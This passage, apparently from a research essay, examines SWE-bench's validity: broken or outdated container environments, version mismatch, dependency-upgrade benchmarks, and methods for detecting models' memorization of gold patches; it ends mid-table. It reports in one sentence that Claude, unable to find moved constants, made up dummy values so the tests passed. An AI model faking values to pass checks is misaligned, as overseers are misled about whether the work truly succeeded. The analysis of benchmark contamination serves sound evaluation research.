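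Bjarnason and colleagues didn't separate the model's randomness from the environment's. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) cites more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs by the company AI21, in which how containers were allocated and how runs were scheduled also changed the pass rate noticeably.

### Epoch AI's upgrade of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 Epoch AI released version 2.0.0 of its own set-up for SWE-bench Verified and retested its key models. Scores rose significantly. Epoch AI changed the scaffold, the environments and the token limits at the same time and doesn't report results for each change alone, so the increase doesn't show how much broken environments had lowered scores.

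The changes may well have affected one another. A larger token budget lets an agent keep working despite a broken installation, so the budget matters more when the environments are bad. A better scaffold may cut off long error messages, which makes the budget last longer. To separate the effects, Epoch AI would have to test all eight combinations of the old and new budget, scaffold and environments, several times each because single runs vary so much. Without those tests, no specific share of the improvement can be attributed to the environments. Epoch AI's default chart now shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards, so readers don't mistake the upgrade for progress in the models.

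### What the maintainers have fixed

The SWE-bench maintainers have been repairing environments almost since the start. SWE-bench's *Changelog* (2024) calls version 1.0.1 of the grading package, from 31 March 2024, the "first working version" and strongly advises against using anything older. That was about five months after the benchmark became public. Some evaluation settings in the versions just before 1.0.1 had needed rechecking.

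In April 2024 the maintainers pinned versions of Python packages and corrected the version of one that the pylint tasks need. These pins evidently covered only part of what pip installs, since Epoch AI still found mostly unpinned versions in later build files. In June the maintainers moved to Docker and made small changes to the installation recipes. Several other entries concern the code that parses test results from the logs, where a mistake can turn a pass into a failure even if the environment works.

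More reports came in after the move. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / swe-bench/SWE-bench issues and pull requests*, a copy of the project's issue list from about early 2025, includes a report that five tasks in Verified failed with the gold patch, which could change a score by at most one percentage point. Other entries concern matplotlib images that wouldn't build, package versions for astropy, and test names that were cut short in the dataset. The maintainers' list shows a report of the wrong test name in astropy-7606 as closed, but Poolside still had to work around the fault in 2026, which suggests that corrections don't always reach people who run the benchmark in their own systems.

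### Repairs and their costs

The most complete repair is to build an image once, check it and store it. Disk space used to be an obstacle, but Epoch AI reduced the images for Verified from 189 to 30 gibibytes by moving large downloads into layers that many tasks share. It could then run all 500 tasks in about an hour on one large machine. However, a stored image also preserves any fault it had when it was built. The image behind a label can also change. Epoch AI's images were all labeled "latest" at release, and whoever controls such a label can attach it to a newer build. A hash, a short code computed from the contents, would reveal the change. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* calls for leaderboards to require a hash of the environment, along with the versions of the scaffold and the dataset.

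Version pins make it possible to rebuild an image, but someone has to find the right versions. Sphinx, for example, uses a package called Jinja2 to produce its pages. According to Ecosyste.ms, a contributor noticed in 2024 that the Sphinx recipe didn't pin Jinja2 and proposed allowing only versions below 3.1. Pip could still choose among those older releases. An exact pin removes that choice, but the build fails if the pinned release disappears, and a complete list of pins can be long.

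A package index filtered by date automates much of this work. It hides every release newer than a chosen date, so pip installs only versions that were available then, including for indirect dependencies. For the Django recipe that requires asgiref 3.3.2 or newer, a cutoff of 20 April 2021 would give version 3.3.4. A cutoff at the end of 2020, closer to the original fix, would make the build fail because no suitable version existed yet. The date therefore has to suit both the recipe and the code. The filter also can't restore deleted files, and Ubuntu packages need their own dated archive.

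Local copies protect against deleted files. Zhu and Rubio-González saved the packages for 94.7% of the Java bugs in BugSwarm, but only 70% of the bugs could run entirely offline, and that group lasted best. *Active-SWE*, a newer set of tasks, enforces the use of local copies with a setting that stops pip from using any package index while the tests run. If a package is missing, the installation fails at once instead of silently fetching a newer version.

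Some tests need a live website, which an evaluator can replace with a stand-in, as Poolside did for httpbin.org. *Arctic-SWE* cut off the network for both the agent and the grading without a stand-in, and nine tasks then timed out every time, although agents had solved each of them in runs with network access. The tests for these tasks post files to httpbin.org or a text-sharing site, or check whether links work. Many evaluators block the network so that agents can't look up the published fix, but this precaution against contamination can break tasks. A stand-in lets the tests run with the network blocked, but someone has to write and maintain it, and it must give the same answers as the real site did when the developers wrote the tests.

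The gold patches still need to be rerun from time to time after any of these repairs. The grading program's command for this, `swebench eval verified --gold`, takes little compute because it involves no AI model. *EvolveNet* (2026) checked all 80 of the Verified tasks it used, and every gold patch passed. If those 80 were a random sample, up to about 3.7% of all tasks could still be broken, which is consistent with the 3.4% that *Arctic-SWE* left out. In DS-1000, a collection of data-science problems, 39 of 400 reference solutions failed the same check, mostly because of the environment. The researchers replaced these with problems that passed, where possible from the same library. This keeps the number of tasks constant but biases the set towards code that keeps working as its environment changes.

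*SWE-Bench++* (2025), which generates new tasks, builds each environment three times, runs the gold patch three times, and keeps only tasks with identical results. For an old benchmark, it also makes sense to run the tests without the gold patch, because a fail-to-pass test that now passes on the unfixed code gives every agent unearned credit. Neither check would catch problems with other tests or with tools the agent might use, since the required tests can pass even when these are broken.

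### When old scores stop being comparable

A repair can change the score of a model that hasn't changed, so a repaired benchmark is a new version. If only the answer key was wrong, the evaluator can grade the old patches again. SWE-bench's program can do this from saved logs, without starting a container. But if the agent worked in a broken environment, its old patch may be worse than the one it would write now, and the evaluator has to run the agent again to find out. Similarly, SWE-bench's maintainers warn that leaderboard results from versions 1 and 2 of their scaffold aren't necessarily comparable, because the versions differ in how the model gives commands and in the temperature setting.

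Terminal-Bench's version numbers show whether a change to the benchmark affects old scores. According to Marten's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a change in the first number means that everyone must rerun the benchmark, because the agent's tasks or environment have changed. A change in the second requires only regrading the old work, and a change in the third leaves old scores valid. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks, removed eight and gave agents a uniform limit of eight hours. These changes followed tests with generous resources of the kind Segato recommends.

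Pinning a previously unpinned package belongs in the third group only if the pin keeps the version that earlier agents used. If the version had already changed, the pin gives new agents a different environment from at least some earlier agents, and those earlier agents need to be rerun.

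## What old code and frozen tools ask of an agent

An environment image can work perfectly and still be out of date. The agent inside it uses versions of the language, libraries and tools from when developers fixed the issue, and programmers have since moved to newer ones.

Django task 5470, the 2015 task with pip 10 that Epoch AI uses as an example, runs on Python 3.5, which stopped getting security fixes in 2020. The matplotlib recipes use Python 3.5 for releases 1.0 to 2.2 and Python 3.8 for releases 3.1 to 3.4, and both Python versions have reached end of life. Environments for newer tasks are also losing support. Brand and Denain pointed out in June 2025 that even Python 3.9, released in 2020, would reach end of life that October.

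### Code that is too new

Models learn from code of many periods, and much of it is newer than these environments. A model may therefore write something that the old Python can't read. Python 3.6 introduced the f-string, a short way to insert a value into text, and programmers now use it constantly:

```python
message = f"Unknown user {name}"            # needs Python 3.6
message = "Unknown user {}".format(name)    # also works in Python 3.5
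```

An f-string is a syntax error in the image for Django 5470. Python parses a whole file before running any of it, so a single f-string makes every test that needs the file fail, and an otherwise correct fix scores zero.

Python 3.5 doesn't support f-strings, so an agent that uses one in a patch for a 3.5 task should see an error as soon as it runs a test. It may miss the error if the scaffold runs commands without activating the task's environment, because the container also has Ubuntu's Python and version 3.11 from conda. A newer Python may accept the f-string, and the patch then fails in grading.

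Libraries cause the same trouble. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that called `histplot` in version 0.9.0 of Seaborn, a library for drawing statistical charts. That version lacks `histplot`, and the model called it even though the researchers had provided official documentation. The older function `distplot` would have worked.

To measure such errors, they had three models write short functions for 316 tasks and tested the functions with older and newer versions of 13 libraries. All three models scored about ten points lower with the older versions. Kimi-K2.5, for example, scored 31.5% with the older versions and 41.4% with the newer ones. Telling it the version numbers raised both scores but left a gap of nine points. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary code, because the researchers had removed every task for which GPT-5.4's solution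 worked with both sets of versions.

Unlike an agent, these models couldn't run their code. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests how much running it helps, using 328 problems, each written for a stated library version released between 2014 and 2023. The best models of the time solved 48% to 51% on the first attempt. When the researchers showed models the error from one test and let them try again, every model gained more than ten percentage points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 48.8% to 65.9%. Running the code evidently catches many of these mistakes, but far from all of them.

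Models are also poor at naming the library versions their own code needs. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), the versions models wrote next to their imports were compatible with the code in only 19.7% to 63.2% of tasks, depending on the model.

An agent that can look up the installed version doesn't always do so. Chen and colleagues describe a BeyondSWE task from behave-django, a testing tool whose repository used Django 2.2 or 3. The agent assumed a much newer Django, searched the web for material about it, and rewrote a set-up method in a newer style. The old test code relied on the method working on each test object separately, so the test suite failed.

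### The cost on SWE-bench

Nobody seems to have isolated how much version mismatch lowers SWE-bench scores. The closest evidence comes from studies of what goes wrong during agents' runs.

In *Beyond Final Code*, Chen, Ma and Jiang (2025) examined 3,977 runs by eight agents on Verified. Runs with at least one Python error succeeded about as often as runs with none (54.6% and 54.4%), but the rate fell to 22.6% for runs with more than 20 errors. The most common types included missing modules and `TypeError`, which Python raises when, for example, a function gets an argument it doesn't accept. Either can result from an old library or an ordinary coding mistake, so counts by type don't show how many errors came from version mismatches.

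*SWE-Compass* (2025) sorted failed runs on its own tasks by root cause. Gaps in technical knowledge accounted for only 5% to 8% of three models' failures. This category presumably includes not knowing an old library, along with many other gaps, but some version errors may have been counted as incomplete fixes instead.

Version mismatch probably has a small effect on SWE-bench scores, because most gold patches are short, the surrounding code shows the style of the period, and the agent can read the installed libraries and run tests. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in Vals AI's run, so it can't have lost more than three points to version mismatch. Weaker models could lose more. A model that has memorized the original fix avoids the problem, because that fix was written for the old version.

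Someone could measure the effect fairly directly by taking failed patches, replacing only the syntax and library calls that are too new, and grading them again. This would not count the steps agents waste on such errors before they submit.

### What an agent doesn't need to know

Old environments also make some things easier. Their libraries mostly predate the models' training, so the training data probably includes the documentation and years of questions about them. A programmer today, by contrast, may well use a release that came out after the model's training cutoff.

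A model can write outdated code even for a familiar library. In one of the problems from Misra and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing of a seaborn chart with the argument `bw`, which version 0.13.0 had replaced with two others. This is the opposite of the `histplot` error. In an old enough environment, using `bw` would have been correct and would have passed the test.

Brand and Denain mention type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a function takes or returns. Python programmers increasingly use them, but the tasks in Verified come from periods and projects that don't reflect this trend. If a project has no type hints, an agent can leave them out or get them wrong without failing the project's tests.

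Agents also avoid some constraints that developers faced at the time. In 2015 Django still supported Python 2.7, so its developers had to write code that worked in both 2.7 and 3.5. The image for task 5470 runs the tests only in 3.5, so a patch can pass even if it would have broken Django for the many users then on 2.7.

### Upgrading dependencies

Because SWE-bench freezes the packages, an agent never has to upgrade a project's dependencies and repair the code that breaks.

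*TimeMachine-bench* (Fujii, Morishita and colleagues, 2026) tests exactly this work. The researchers took Python repositories from The Stack v2, a large collection of GitHub code, and used a package index filtered by date to set up the same code in two environments. One has the packages available when the code was written, and the other has those available on 31 July 2025. Among the repositories whose tests passed in the old environment, 36.8% had at least one failing test in the new one. After excluding timeouts and faults inside the packages themselves, the researchers had 1,145 repositories. They can produce a later edition by changing the second date.

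In one example, code from April 2023 adds a row to a table with the `append` method of pandas, a data library. Pandas has since removed that method, so the agent has to use `pd.concat` instead.

One of the researchers checked 196 repositories by hand and kept 100 that a person could repair within two hours by editing Python files. Claude Sonnet 4 got the tests to pass in 99 of them and GPT-5 in 91. But the median repair changes only two lines, and the agents could run the grading tests up to ten times. The researchers call the results an optimistic upper bound.

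The pass rates also include some poor edits. On average, only 78.0% of the lines Claude changed and 54.2% of the lines GPT-5 changed belonged to the smallest repair the researcher had found, counting failed repositories as zero. In one repository, some constants had moved to another part of a networking library. Claude tried several places, didn't find them, and made up dummy values, and the tests still passed.

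Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, found upgrades much harder. Their benchmark, DEPBENCH, has 203 tasks from five package ecosystems, and only ten of the tasks are in Python. They started from pull requests in which a bot had raised a version number and a person then had to change the code. They split each one into the upgrade, the repair and the new tests, and kept it only if it gave these four results:

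| Dependency | Code | Tests | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Original | Original | Pass |
| New | Original | New | Fail |
| New | Repaired | New | Pass |
| Old | Repaired | New | Fail |

The middle two rows work like SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests. The last row excludes pull requests whose repair would pass without the upgrade, such as an unrelated bug fix that came with a new version number. In one task, the file-finding library glob goes from version 8 to version 10, and `glob.sync` becomes `globSync`. The repaired code fails with the old glob, which doesn't have `globSync`.

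The agent gets the old repository, an instruction to upgrade and one hour, but not the new tests. GPT-5.5 in the Copilot CLI scaffold solved the most tasks, 100 of 203 (49.3%). The same model solved only 70 in the Claude Code scaffold. All ten combinations of model and scaffold failed on the same 65 tasks.

AI models then labelled the causes of all 1,262 failed runs, often giving one run several labels:

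| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Agent updated some of the affected code but missed the rest | 36.5% |
| Code ran but behaved wrongly after the upgrade | 31.5% |
| Agent misdiagnosed what had broken | 28.6% |

The shares are rough because the two models that assigned the labels agreed only moderately, but individual cases are clearer. When a GitLab library changed its IDs from `int` to the larger `int64`, two agents updated one part of the project but left a helper function that converted them back to `int`. In another task, the new version of a database query engine reports an error when a whole number grows too large. Two agents added code to preserve the old behaviour, but the tests required the error.

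Part of the gap between 99% and 49.3% comes from the set-up. In TimeMachine-bench, the new packages are already installed and the agent can see which tests fail. In DEPBENCH, the agent has to upgrade the packages and work out what has changed. Model strength can't explain the gap, since Claude Sonnet 4 is much older than GPT-5.5. Models newer than GPT-5.5 may do better on DEPBENCH.

BeyondSWE also includes 178 migration tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 44.4% of them, or 48.6% with a prompt that encouraged web searches. These rates are close to the DEPBENCH result, but Luo and colleagues found that some of the tasks aren't really about upgrades. One of them mainly changes how a program scores multiple-choice answers.

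### Old fixes and present-day work

Programmers do work with old code, and Brand and Denain defend the benchmark partly on this ground. Companies often keep using Python versions past their end of life. Brand and Denain looked at a 2019 issue about moving Django projects from Python 2 to Python 3, and at a few similar ones, and found that the fixes use features that still work today. Augustin's two lines are also valid in any current version of Python. For fixes this small, the age of the language matters little, because an agent has to work out where the check belongs, and that takes the same reasoning in 2026 as in 2019.

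However, most of these tasks don't resemble the usual work on old systems. Task 5470 concerned what was, in 2015, the newest development version of Django. Someone maintaining a 2015 website today would rarely repair Django itself, and would more likely change the site's own code, work around the bug or upgrade. The site may also be private, poorly tested and full of its own conventions, unlike the popular open-source libraries in SWE-bench.

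The age of the tasks therefore gives little reason to doubt that a high-scoring agent can fix small faults in established Python libraries, but much more reason not to assume that it can handle maintenance in general. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than GPT-5.5, scored 96.2% on Verified in Vals AI's run, while GPT-5.5 solved fewer than half of the DEPBENCH tasks. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because DEPBENCH includes only upgrades that a bot couldn't finish alone, mostly in languages other than Python. But the failures in TimeMachine-bench's new environments suggest that such repairs are often needed. A team that wants an agent to keep its dependencies current should test it on that job, which it could do using its own repositories and the package versions available on two different dates.

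## How models come to know the answers, and how recall is tested

Augustin's two lines probably appear in a recent model's training data, perhaps many times. The model may still be unable to reproduce them, because a model can repeat only a small part of its training data word for word.

Outsiders can't search the training data of the leading commercial models, so they test for *recall* by asking a model for task details that are in neither the prompt nor the repository. The results are hard to interpret because a correct answer can also come from general knowledge of Django or a good guess.

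### Routes into the training data

The most ordinary way for a model to learn an answer is from the fixed code itself. Every copy of Django made after the fix contains the corrected login routine, including many forks and the packages in Linux distributions such as Debian. These copies show the right code without linking it to a bug. Release notes add a little more, since they name new features and the version that introduced each one. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 drew on such notes during a Django task.

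Issue and pull-request pages link a problem to its fix. Together they contain the complaint, the discussion, the changed lines and the new tests, which is nearly everything in a SWE-bench task. A company doesn't have to collect these pages itself. Brand and Denain point to The Stack and SWE-Fixer, two public datasets with GitHub issues and pull requests.

Publishing and using the benchmark has also created new copies of its answers. The dataset includes the gold patches, and the patches that agents submit to the leaderboard are public. Articles about contamination also quote solutions, such as OpenAI's analysis, which prints the gold patches of three tasks.

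Models can also learn about the answers when developers train them on tasks built the same way as SWE-bench's. If some of these tasks come from the same projects as the test, the model is trained on other bugs in those projects, sometimes in the same files, even if the training set contains no test tasks.

Some environment images also retained later repository history. Evaluators now remove it, but that doesn't affect what a model learned earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro with a stricter test setup, still lists memorization among its limitations, because the public fixes are older than the models.

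Some training data can be inspected. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) searched three versions of The Stack for the 12 projects behind SWE-bench Lite and found 10 or 11 of them in each. Finding a project doesn't prove that a particular fix is there, since the copy may be older than the fix.

Zhou and colleagues searched the training data of StarCoder, an open model, for SWE-bench content and had experts check the matches (cited in Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025, *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*). They found duplicates for 10.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8.7% of those in the full benchmark. StarCoder is an old model, so the share for current models could be much higher.

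### Fixes written into the issue

In some tasks, the prompt contains the answer. For *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Aleithan and colleagues read through the tasks that GPT-4 had solved with the SWE-agent scaffold. For 32.67% of the successful patches, they found the solution in the issue report or its comments, which they counted as leakage. A later thesis version puts the share at 33.47%, including fixes that the text reveals only indirectly.

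Brand and Denain don't regard such hints as leaks. They point out that many projects' bug report forms ask for a suggested fix. A suggestion can also differ from the final fix, as it did slightly in a task they describe from the mathematics library SymPy. They concede that such hints matter for interpreting the scores.

The share of tasks with usable hints is probably well below a third. Aleithan and colleagues looked only at solved tasks, and an agent is more likely to solve a task if the issue contains the answer. They also counted hints in comments, which the dataset stores in a separate field. fourpostmaun2, a commenter in an online discussion of the study, quotes SWE-bench's creators as saying that leaderboard entries may not use that field, so an agent on the leaderboard should see only the title and description.

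The thesis also reports that the agent's resolve rate falls from 12.47% to 4.58% when the problematic tasks are removed. This drop combines the effects of hints and weak tests. Because the screening covered only tasks the agent had solved, removing some of them could only lower the score.

Brand and Denain seem right that a hint in the issue isn't contamination. It helps every agent equally, whatever its training data, and a benchmark of new issues would contain hints too. But hints make recall harder to test. If the prompt includes Augustin's description and the model then writes his two lines, it may have copied them from the prompt.

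### Naming the file from the issue alone

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed to change. The models couldn't see any code or a list of files. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the gold patch.

OpenAI's o3 did best on Verified, with 76%. Liang and colleagues then tried the same question on several comparison sets. These include 200 random SWE-bench tasks from outside Verified, and newer issues from the same 12 projects, mostly from after SWE-bench's creators had collected their data. Another set comes from seven popular Python projects that SWE-bench doesn't use, such as pandas and PyTorch, and the last from 11 projects in the language C#. The averages below are calculated from the values in the paper's charts:

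| Set | Tasks | o3 | Average of ten models | Average for issues without file paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 69% | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% | 39% |
| Other popular Python projects | 245 | 55% | 50% | 37% |
| C# projects | 75 | 30% | 25% | 12% |

The paper's text and charts don't quite match. The text gives a range of 50% to 68% for the newer issues, but the chart shows 43% to 59%. The text also gives 53% as the best result on other Python projects, but the chart shows Claude 4 Opus at 56%. Both the text and the charts show lower accuracy on newer issues.

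Some issues mention the file, for example in an error message, so Liang and colleagues repeated the analysis without issues that contained file paths or import statements (last column). This left 365 of the 500 tasks in Verified. Scores fell everywhere, but the gap between Verified and the newer issues grew slightly.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised individual tasks and are also biased towards the 12 projects. Their charts support the first claim better than the second. If the models were biased towards these projects, they should do better on newer issues from them than on issues from other projects, but the averages are the same. That doesn't rule out familiarity with the 12 projects, since the models were surely also trained on a lot of code from other projects such as pandas and PyTorch.

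Other things could lower the scores on newer issues. A project may have moved or renamed files since the model's training data was collected, so the old path would count as wrong. Newer bugs may also be in less obvious places. But some of the newer issues may be in the training data, which would make the gap look too small.

The C# result is weaker evidence. The C# projects are about as large as the Python ones, averaging 717 files against 764, and their issues are slightly longer. But the models may have read much less C#, and C# projects name and arrange their files differently, so the models could score worse on C# even if they remembered no SWE-bench tasks.

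### One file or all of them

Prathifkumar and colleagues asked two Claude models a similar question, but also counted how often they named every file in the fix. For comparison they used BeetleBox, a collection of bug reports, and SWE-rebench, which regularly adds new tasks. From BeetleBox they took 500 issues in five well-known projects, including Ansible and LangChain. The SWE-rebench tasks date from January and September 2025, after the November 2024 training cutoff that they give for the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results were:

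| Set | All files, from the issue alone | At least one file, from the issue alone | At least one file, given a list of all files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% | 74.0% |

Much of the gap in the first column, 65% on Verified against 12.2% on BeetleBox, probably comes from the number of files in each fix. When Claude named at least one correct file, it had named all of them 89% of the time on Verified and 28% of the time on BeetleBox. The Verified figure is what one would expect if most fixes there change a single file. The second column is the fairer comparison, and in it scores on Verified are 1.7 to 2.1 times as high.

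The third column makes the result harder to attribute to memory of the tasks. Once Claude could see the names of all the files, it did slightly better on the issues from January 2025 than on Verified, though it can't have seen the fixes for the January issues in training. It could evidently work out the right file from the issue and the file names. Without the list, it lacked the layout of the project, so its advantage on Verified may largely come from knowing how Django and the other projects arrange their files.

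### Reproducing the code

In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues tested recall of code, which is more specific than a file name. They deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to write them again, given the issue, the rest of the file and the names of the missing functions. The score was the share of five-token sequences in the model's answer that also occur in the fixed code. Claude 4 Opus scored highest, with 34.9% on Verified, 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other Python projects.

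Most of a function usually stays the same when someone fixes a bug in it. A model that remembers the *unfixed* function would therefore also score well, but this memory is worth little in the benchmark, since an agent can read the unfixed function in the repository. To allow for this, Liang and colleagues subtracted the overlap with the old version:

$$\Delta_5 = \text{overlap with the fixed function} - \text{overlap with the unfixed function}$$

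On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 4 Opus's output was about six points closer to the fixed version of the code than to the unfixed one. On newer issues, the output of six of the eight models tested was closer to the unfixed version, even though the models could again use the issue text to work out what to change. This comparison is better evidence than raw overlap that models remember fixes, but the differences are small.

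In a third experiment, the models received only the lines just before each place that the gold patch changes, without the issue, and had to write what came next. Depending on the model, they reproduced at least one changed passage exactly for 11.7% to 31.6% of the tasks in Verified. Many of the passages are only a line or two long, and Liang and colleagues didn't run this test on any other set of tasks, so it's unclear how many a model would get right by writing the most natural next line.

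Ordinary code is predictable, so an overlap between a model's output and the original text that would be suspicious in an essay can be normal in a program. Ramos and colleagues tested this with Python and Java files from 2024 projects that the models were unlikely to have seen. Given the preceding code, the models exactly predicted about 48% of the sampled five-token sequences in the Python files.

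Ramos and colleagues also measured how probable a model considers the fixed file. For a file of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the average negative log-likelihood is

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The score would be zero if the model were certain of every token. CodeGen-Multi, an open model from 2022, scored 0.38 on SWE-bench Lite, or a typical probability of 68% for each correct token. That was lower than its scores on new code, which suggests it was familiar with the benchmark. Llama 3.1, a newer model with much more training data, had fairly even scores across most sets. The method needs the model's internal probabilities, which companies generally don't provide for their commercial models.

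### Comparing finished patches with the gold patch

Evaluators can also look for recall in ordinary benchmark runs. SWE-bench (2025) published a script that checks whether an agent's patch contains every part of the gold patch word for word, ignoring comments. In submissions to SWE-bench Verified, an average of 6.7% of patches did, or about 34 of 500, and the highest normal value was 13%.

One submission stood out with a match rate of 78.7%, but it contained 2,236 patches instead of 500. For the tasks in Verified, the match rate was a normal 3.2%. Someone had most likely uploaded gold patches for the rest by mistake. A high match rate is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove memorization or cheating.

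A low rate of exact matches doesn't rule out recall, because an agent can reproduce a memorized fix in different words. An exact match doesn't prove recall either, since there may be only one sensible way to write a short fix, or the issue may contain the fix.

Anthropic uses a more flexible check, according to *Benchmark Contamination*, an unofficial summary of the company's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model. Another Claude model compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that it was memorized. It ignores similarities that any competent programmer would produce and looks for distinctive ones, such as an identical comment. Matching comments are good evidence because a patch can pass the tests without them, but the SWE-bench script discards comments.

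According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a newer set of coding tasks, the main SWE-bench scores Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.7 exclude tasks with signs of memorization.

Newer benchmarks give mixed results. *DDBench* (2026) tests debugging in distributed systems (programs that run across many computers). Of 204 successful patches, 44 had no line in common with the developers' fix. A closer analysis of 155 of the others found none identical to the developers' fix, although 38 did the same thing in a slightly different way. *SWE Atlas* also found little similarity, and both papers caution that such checks can't exclude memorization.

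*E2E-SWE* (2026) shows that recall also occurs in newer models. In each of its 186 tasks, an agent builds a whole program from a specification based on a public repository. The paper measures the share of 12-token sequences in the agent's code that also appear in the original. For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, this share exceeded half on 24 to 30 tasks, and three quarters on 8 to 13. For eight other models, it never exceeded half. All the models had to meet the same specifications, so the specifications alone can't explain the overlap, and the three Claude models have very probably memorized some of the original code.

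### Asking the model for the answer

In February 2026 OpenAI tested recall directly by having GPT-5 question other models about each task in Verified. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It then had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reveal details of the task, and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated every answer from no contamination to strong contamination. Because GPT-5 had the solution and might have revealed it, a second judge checked the strong cases for leaks. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

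The best of these is django-11099. Django's rule for valid usernames accepted a name with a line break at the end, because the symbol `$` in a Python search pattern also matches just before a final line break. The fix replaces it with `\Z` in two places:

```python
regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'     # before
regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'    # after
```

Gemini 3 Flash produced both changes, with the correct file, classes and line numbers. The prompt identified the task only by its ID, which is the project's name and a number. A bug in username checking can't be inferred from that, so Gemini must have memorized the fix.

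The example for Claude Opus 4.5 is less convincing. Asked about a task from Astropy, Claude quoted a comment and the four lines of code beneath it word for word. OpenAI presents this as recall of the change, but the gold patch deletes those lines, so they were already in Astropy before the fix, and an agent working on the task would find them in the repository. Claude clearly remembered Astropy's code. It also said that the fix had removed or changed these lines, but it could have inferred this from the prompt, which said that the aim was to stop an automatic conversion that the lines perform.

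OpenAI found signs of contamination in every model it tested, but did not report an overall rate or results for held-out tasks. It ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, where recall was much rarer and no model produced a complete gold patch. This comparison is useful but imperfect, because Pro's fixes are longer and so harder to reproduce in full.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, do give rates, and used people as judges. They divided each issue in Verified into small pieces of information and ordered them from general to specific. A model first saw the task's ID and a few general pieces. After each answer, experts checked whether it contained details of the real task that the prompt hadn't mentioned, then either revealed more of the issue or asked for something more concrete. They sorted the results into four categories:

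| Category | What the model produced |
|---|---|
| No valid recall | Nothing specific to the task beyond the prompt |
| File or symbol recall | The affected files, functions or classes |
| Repair-logic recall | The main idea of the fix |
| Patch or test recall | Actual changed lines, or details of the tests |

Every model showed what the paper calls clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is more reliable, because the higher one would include correct guesses. A model with general knowledge of Django can often name the right file from part of the issue, and an experienced programmer can often guess the main idea of a fix. Even the 18% may include some lucky guesses at short patches.

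Chen, Yang and colleagues report no such probe on held-out tasks, so it's unknown how often the experts would have judged that a model was recalling an answer when it couldn't have been. They had suitable tasks, because their separate experiment with disguised repositories used 110 issues from after the release of one of their models.

### Asking the same question five times

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, starts from the idea that a model which remembers an answer will give the same one every time, while a model that works it out will vary. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted nine tasks from Verified five times each, in separate sessions. In the main runs it saw only the issue text. The method combines similarity to the gold patch, $\bar g$, with the variety among the five answers, $d$, and the spread of their similarity to the gold patch, $\sigma_g$:

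$$\text{contamination score} = 0.5\,\bar g + 0.3\,(1-d) + 0.2\,(1-\sigma_g)$$

Two tasks, Augustin's django-11451 and the username bug django-11099, scored above 0.95. For each, Claude wrote the same patch five times, in about five seconds and without any analysis. In separate runs inside containers, all ten patches passed the tests. On a third task, astropy-7606, Claude also gave almost the same answer each time, but it didn't resemble the gold patch. Song suggests that Claude had memorized a different solution, perhaps from an online discussion.

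Nine tasks and one model are a very small basis for general claims, as Song acknowledges. The reported statistics also make the result look stronger than it is. Song finds that the scores perfectly separate contaminated from genuine answers, with a probability of about 1.2% that this happened by chance. But the grouping is based on the same behaviour that the scores measure. After the test, Song moved astropy-7606 into the contaminated group and astropy-13236 out of it. With the three tasks that Song originally suspected, the same calculation gives about 4.8% (4 in 84).

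The suspected Django tasks are also much easier than the control tasks, which Song chose partly because most agents fail them. A model would probably solve a two-line problem the same way five times and a hard one five different ways, whether or not it remembered the answers. Augustin's issue even contains the solution. Still, Claude's patch matched the gold patch exactly, including its location in a file that Claude hadn't seen, so Claude must at least have remembered that part of Django.

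OpenAI had reported strong contamination in Claude Opus 4.5 on the task Astropy-13236. In Song's test of the same task, Opus 4.6 gave five different answers, and none of its patches passed. Song calls OpenAI's label a false positive and suggests that contamination can differ between versions of a model. A simpler explanation is that Opus 4.5 had recalled the old code and not the fix.

### Telling memory from familiarity and inference

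These probes can easily mislead. Given the title of Augustin's issue, "ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None", a model might name the correct file, `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`, because it memorized this bug. It could also have learned where Django keeps its login code without having seen the bug. Or it could have learned little about Django and infer from "authenticate" and "Backend" that the path ends in something like `auth/backends.py`. Liang and colleagues filtered out issues that contain file paths, but that doesn't remove this last possibility, because the names of classes and functions remain.

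Only comparisons can separate these explanations:

| What the model receives | Can it remember the task? | Can knowing the project help? | Can names in the issue help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A SWE-bench issue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
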